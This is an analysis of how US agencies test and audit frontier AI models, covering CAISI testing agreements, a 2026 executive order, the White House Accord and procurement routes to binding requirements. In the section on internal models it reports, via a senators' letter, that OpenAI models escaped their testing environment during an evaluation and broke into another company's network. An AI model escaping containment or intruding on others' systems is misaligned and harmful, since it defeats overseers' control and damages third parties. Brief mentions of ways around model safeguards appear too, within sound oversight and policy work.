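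Tillipman considers technical controls the most meaningful protection in theory. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud and controls the filters around them, so it could block a forbidden request as it happens. Tillipman asks which contract term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. Events since her March article favour the Pentagon. The June memorandum tells agencies not to let a company block their systems, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", a developer that did so could risk a designation of its own.

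Contracts can at least work sooner than the legislation she would prefer. From 2024 Anthropic's terms placed specific limits on two uses of its model, but those limits lasted only as long as the Pentagon accepted them. In the lawsuits, both courts ruled on whether the government could exclude Anthropic, and neither decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

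If a statute set the limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by finding a more compliant supplier, and a developer would not lose business by insisting on them. Congress could instead expressly authorise the uses that Anthropic refuses to support.

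## Voluntary testing of frontier models and the White House Accord: could contracts make them binding?

Federal agencies can test the AI models they buy, but the contract clauses they adopted in 2026 do not require a developer to have a new model checked for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Some developers voluntarily let the government test models before release. In September 2026, six companies also promised, in an accord with the White House, to have outside auditors check their safety controls. Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman argues that agencies could make this kind of cooperation a condition of federal business without any new law.

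### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards agency NIST, does much of the testing of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability available. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with CAISI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often provide a version with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

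Forty evaluations in 21 months is about two a month. The count includes models already on the market, and NIST doesn't say how thorough each evaluation was. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary, so a developer could apparently get a bad result and release the model anyway.

President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of his executive order, sets out how it works:

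1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early to help them protect critical infrastructure.

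The same section gives agencies no authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Tillipman, some critics had feared that a voluntary review would become a mandatory licence. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before its scheduled start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later the president signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

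The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered. The access period also depends on a planned release, so it does not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, although the developer may still ask the government to assess that model.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Tillipman gives several reasons why companies would embrace an order that can't compel them. They could help write the terms, and cooperating voluntarily gives them a good argument against a mandate. They also wanted federal contracts, and had just seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

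The order's denial of licensing power did not affect other laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export control power to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Five Democratic senators describe what followed in a letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department had acted on a security concern that it later described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. It lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation.

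The senators don't suggest that Anthropic refused a test. But if a developer declines to join the voluntary framework, the government can still take its product off the market by other means.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. The White House discussed the framework with companies the next day. By 10 September it still had not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

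The day before, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, had asked the president to release the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of it, but wanted to know the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

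Tillipman defends keeping the test questions secret, because developers would otherwise prepare for them. But she objects to keeping the standard secret as well, and to offering no way to challenge a designation. Her objection would be stronger if agencies used the results in purchasing, because a small developer can't prepare a bid to meet a threshold it has never seen.

CAISI has also become less open. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the president signed the order, officials told the office to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they put the order into effect.

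### What the six companies promised

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

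| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
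| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the companies' 2023 commitments, the Accord calls for an outside check on whether each company keeps its commitments. That check may be weak, because an auditor who asks only whether controls operate as intended could pass a company whose controls were designed to do little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them.

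Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI announced in 2024 and 2026. Only Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had publicly agreed to both testing and auditing, should an agency want both.

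Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law could create some pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC might have a case against a company that falsely told the public it had passed an audit, but a company that openly skipped the audit would be harder to pursue.

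The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could expose them to antitrust claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), since plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. If an agency set the standard instead, the companies would have less need to agree on one among themselves.

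### Three routes to a requirement

Tillipman describes three ways for voluntary testing to become a requirement: a statute, government-wide purchasing rules, or the terms of individual solicitations.

Congress has not passed a purchasing law for frontier testing like the one it passed for accessible technology. Crowell & Moring describes a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes internal risk management and independent evaluation but seems to regulate developers directly. The five senators also asked for a statute, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports a similar call from the technology group Chamber of Progress. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Baker Botts notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Congress took eleven years to write the cloud security programme FedRAMP into law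 and never passed the 2024 hospital plan.

Purchasing rules have moved much faster. The budget office published its political neutrality memo in December 2025, and the Energy Department had a contract clause in place by May 2026. GSA went from its first draft AI clause to a binding one in about seven months. The first draft would have given contractors on GSA's standing catalogue 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026).

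Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints about the second draft of GSA's AI clause, including that it might exclude open-source AI. GSA narrowed the clause but still brought it into force. An order to buy only from developers that had taken part in frontier testing could likewise be narrowed and still take effect. It could also be dropped as quickly as the software attestation was, or lose its outside checks as the Pentagon's CMMC programme did for defence contractors.

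An agency needs the least authority to act through an individual solicitation. It could give a better rating to bidders that take part in frontier testing, or consider their participation when deciding whether they are responsible enough to receive a contract. Tillipman gives no example of a solicitation that does this. The most relevant groundwork she mentions is a March 2026 agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform where agencies test and adopt AI.

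An agency could give bidders credit for taking part in testing, but it would have to be careful not to reward the NSA's designation itself. Tillipman compares the designation to a risk label, because it means a model is capable enough to be dangerous, not that it is safe. A losing bidder could challenge the terms of the solicitation, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them.

Solicitations also reflect the buyer's priorities, and an agency with leverage over a supplier will not necessarily ask for more safety. The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to press Anthropic to drop two safety limits.

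### A "greenlight" for federal contracts

Three weeks before the June order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to use contracts to enforce reviews of new models. Its president, Brad Carson, proposed that a developer get federal contracts only if it completed a pre-deployment evaluation based on NIST and CAISI methods and received "a greenlight for release".

The reviews would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Carson wanted the government to count affiliates together, so that a company could not avoid review by splitting itself up. The reviews would cover cyber risks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The June order adopted the idea of early access, but not the contract condition or the greenlight.

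The proposal's main advantage is that the government could start without waiting for Congress. Carson also wanted a statute, because a later president could easily reverse an order. The statute would set up an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

The word "greenlight" suggests that reviewers could also refuse. For a developer that depends on federal work, the condition would then act as a licence, which is what critics of the June order feared. For other developers, it might be too weak to matter. Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year from federal contracts, and its new model would bring in $3 billion a year from other customers. If the review delays the release by a month, the developer loses $250 million, more than a year's federal income. It would lose less by releasing the model on time and giving up the contracts. If the reviewers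 could finish while the developer was still running its own tests, the review would not delay the release and the condition might work.

The government could also abuse a power to refuse. For example, the Pentagon might be asked to review a model while fighting its developer in court. Carson suggested that reviewers should step aside if their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That would help with ordinary conflicts of interest, but would offer little protection against a president who had personally ordered agencies to drop a company.

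Some opponents worry about competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from rivals, according to Baker Botts. Carson's thresholds would exempt small developers from the cost of a review. However, if agencies began to treat a completed review as a credential, an exempt developer might lose bids because it hadn't been reviewed. Letting small developers volunteer for the same review would solve this, if CAISI had time to review them.

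The senators warn in their letter that customers may turn to Chinese models if they can't rely on access to American ones. As evidence, they note that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after Commerce suspended Anthropic's models, but share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. The senators also object mainly to sudden, unexplained restrictions, and they asked for clear public standards. A published test with a fixed deadline would be much more predictable.

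Capacity is a more practical problem. Tillipman says CAISI lacks the resources and legal backing it needs. If every large developer needed approval for each major model, a backlog would delay releases, and officials would be tempted to grant waivers. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, and that the NSA supply classified details about threats. The Pentagon's experience with CMMC suggests that the government should train those assessors before it sets a deadline, although there are far fewer frontier developers than defence contractors.

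### A hypothetical schedule for the audit pledge

The Accord's audit pledge would be easier to put into contracts than a greenlight, because an audit of a company's controls doesn't have to delay a release. The schedule below is hypothetical, and no agency has proposed it. Only the first row describes existing promises.

| Stage | Contract term | Who verifies | What a company could lose | Models used only inside the company |
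|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge, from January 2027 | None | An auditor that the company hires | Its reputation | The controls apply during training, but the Accord does not settle which models the auditor examines |
| Reporting, fiscal 2028 | State whether an outside auditor has assessed the controls, when, and for which models | Nobody routinely; whistleblowers may report false statements | Payment until it files the report; damages if it lies | The company must say whether the audit included them |
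| Discriminator, fiscal 2029 | A better rating for a bidder with a report from an accredited auditor | The auditor, with CAISI rechecking a sample | Rating points, and perhaps the contract | An audit that includes them earns extra credit |
| Floor, fiscal 2030 | No new contract without a current report, with 180 days to fix minor gaps | The auditor, with CAISI rechecking a sample | All new federal contracts for AI | The audit must include them |

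The reporting year would show how many developers had kept their promise and how much the audits differed. A company that had skipped the audit could admit it without penalty. CAISI would use the year to write a common standard, because auditors could not compare companies fairly if each chose its own controls.

The developer with $200 million in federal contracts illustrates the later stages. Suppose an audit costs it $10 million a year and raises its chance of keeping the contracts from 60% to 70%. That increase is worth $20 million a year, so the developer pays for the audit. If its rivals do the same, its chance may fall back to 60%, but dropping the audit would then lower it further. This does not apply to a developer with no competitors for the work.

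Under the floor, the developer would lose its whole 60% chance, worth $120 million a year, if it refused an audit. The government could therefore demand a much more expensive audit at this stage, but it still could not make the developer accept the one-month delay, which would cost $250 million.

The schedule would also have to survive a change of president. The discriminator would begin in October 2028, a month before an election, and the floor would begin nine months into the next administration. A developer that expected a new president to cancel the floor might delay paying for a more demanding audit. A faster schedule would reduce that risk but leave less time to accredit auditors.

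### Models that never leave the company

The schedule is hardest to enforce for models that a developer uses only internally, but these models can still do harm. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network. A review tied to release might not have come in time to prevent this.

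A federal buyer normally sets terms for the product it receives. GSA's final clause exempts models that a contractor uses only internally, so a condition on those models would go against the most recent federal practice. The condition would also be harder to enforce through the False Claims Act, because under *Escobar* a requirement must matter to the government's decision to pay. That is easier to show for a chatbot the government bought than for a research model it never used. The agency would have a stronger case if it explained in the solicitation how the internal model affects the product, for example by writing the product's code or training its next version.

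Americans for Responsible Innovation has made two other proposals. In May, after unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, it recommended incident reporting for both released and unreleased models. In October it proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Under both proposals, the government would learn about internal models but would gain no say over how companies use them.

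### Illinois's direct duty

A 2026 Illinois law goes further than the Accord by requiring safety audits. Crowell & Moring places it among a wave of state laws, others of which require transparency plans or reports of serious incidents. Because the law applies to developers directly, they can't avoid the audit by giving up government contracts. A legislature can also write internal models into the law without having to show that they affect something the state has bought.

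Passing a state law takes longer than adding a contract clause, but a new governor can't repeal the law alone. Its weakness is that Congress could override it with a federal law.

A federal contract condition could build on the state laws. In autumn 2026, California created a process for validating AI auditors, which could give federal agencies a list of acceptable auditors. If agencies also accepted audits done for Illinois, developers covered by that state's law would pay little extra to meet the federal condition. The condition would then mainly affect developers that sell to the federal government but fall outside the Illinois law.
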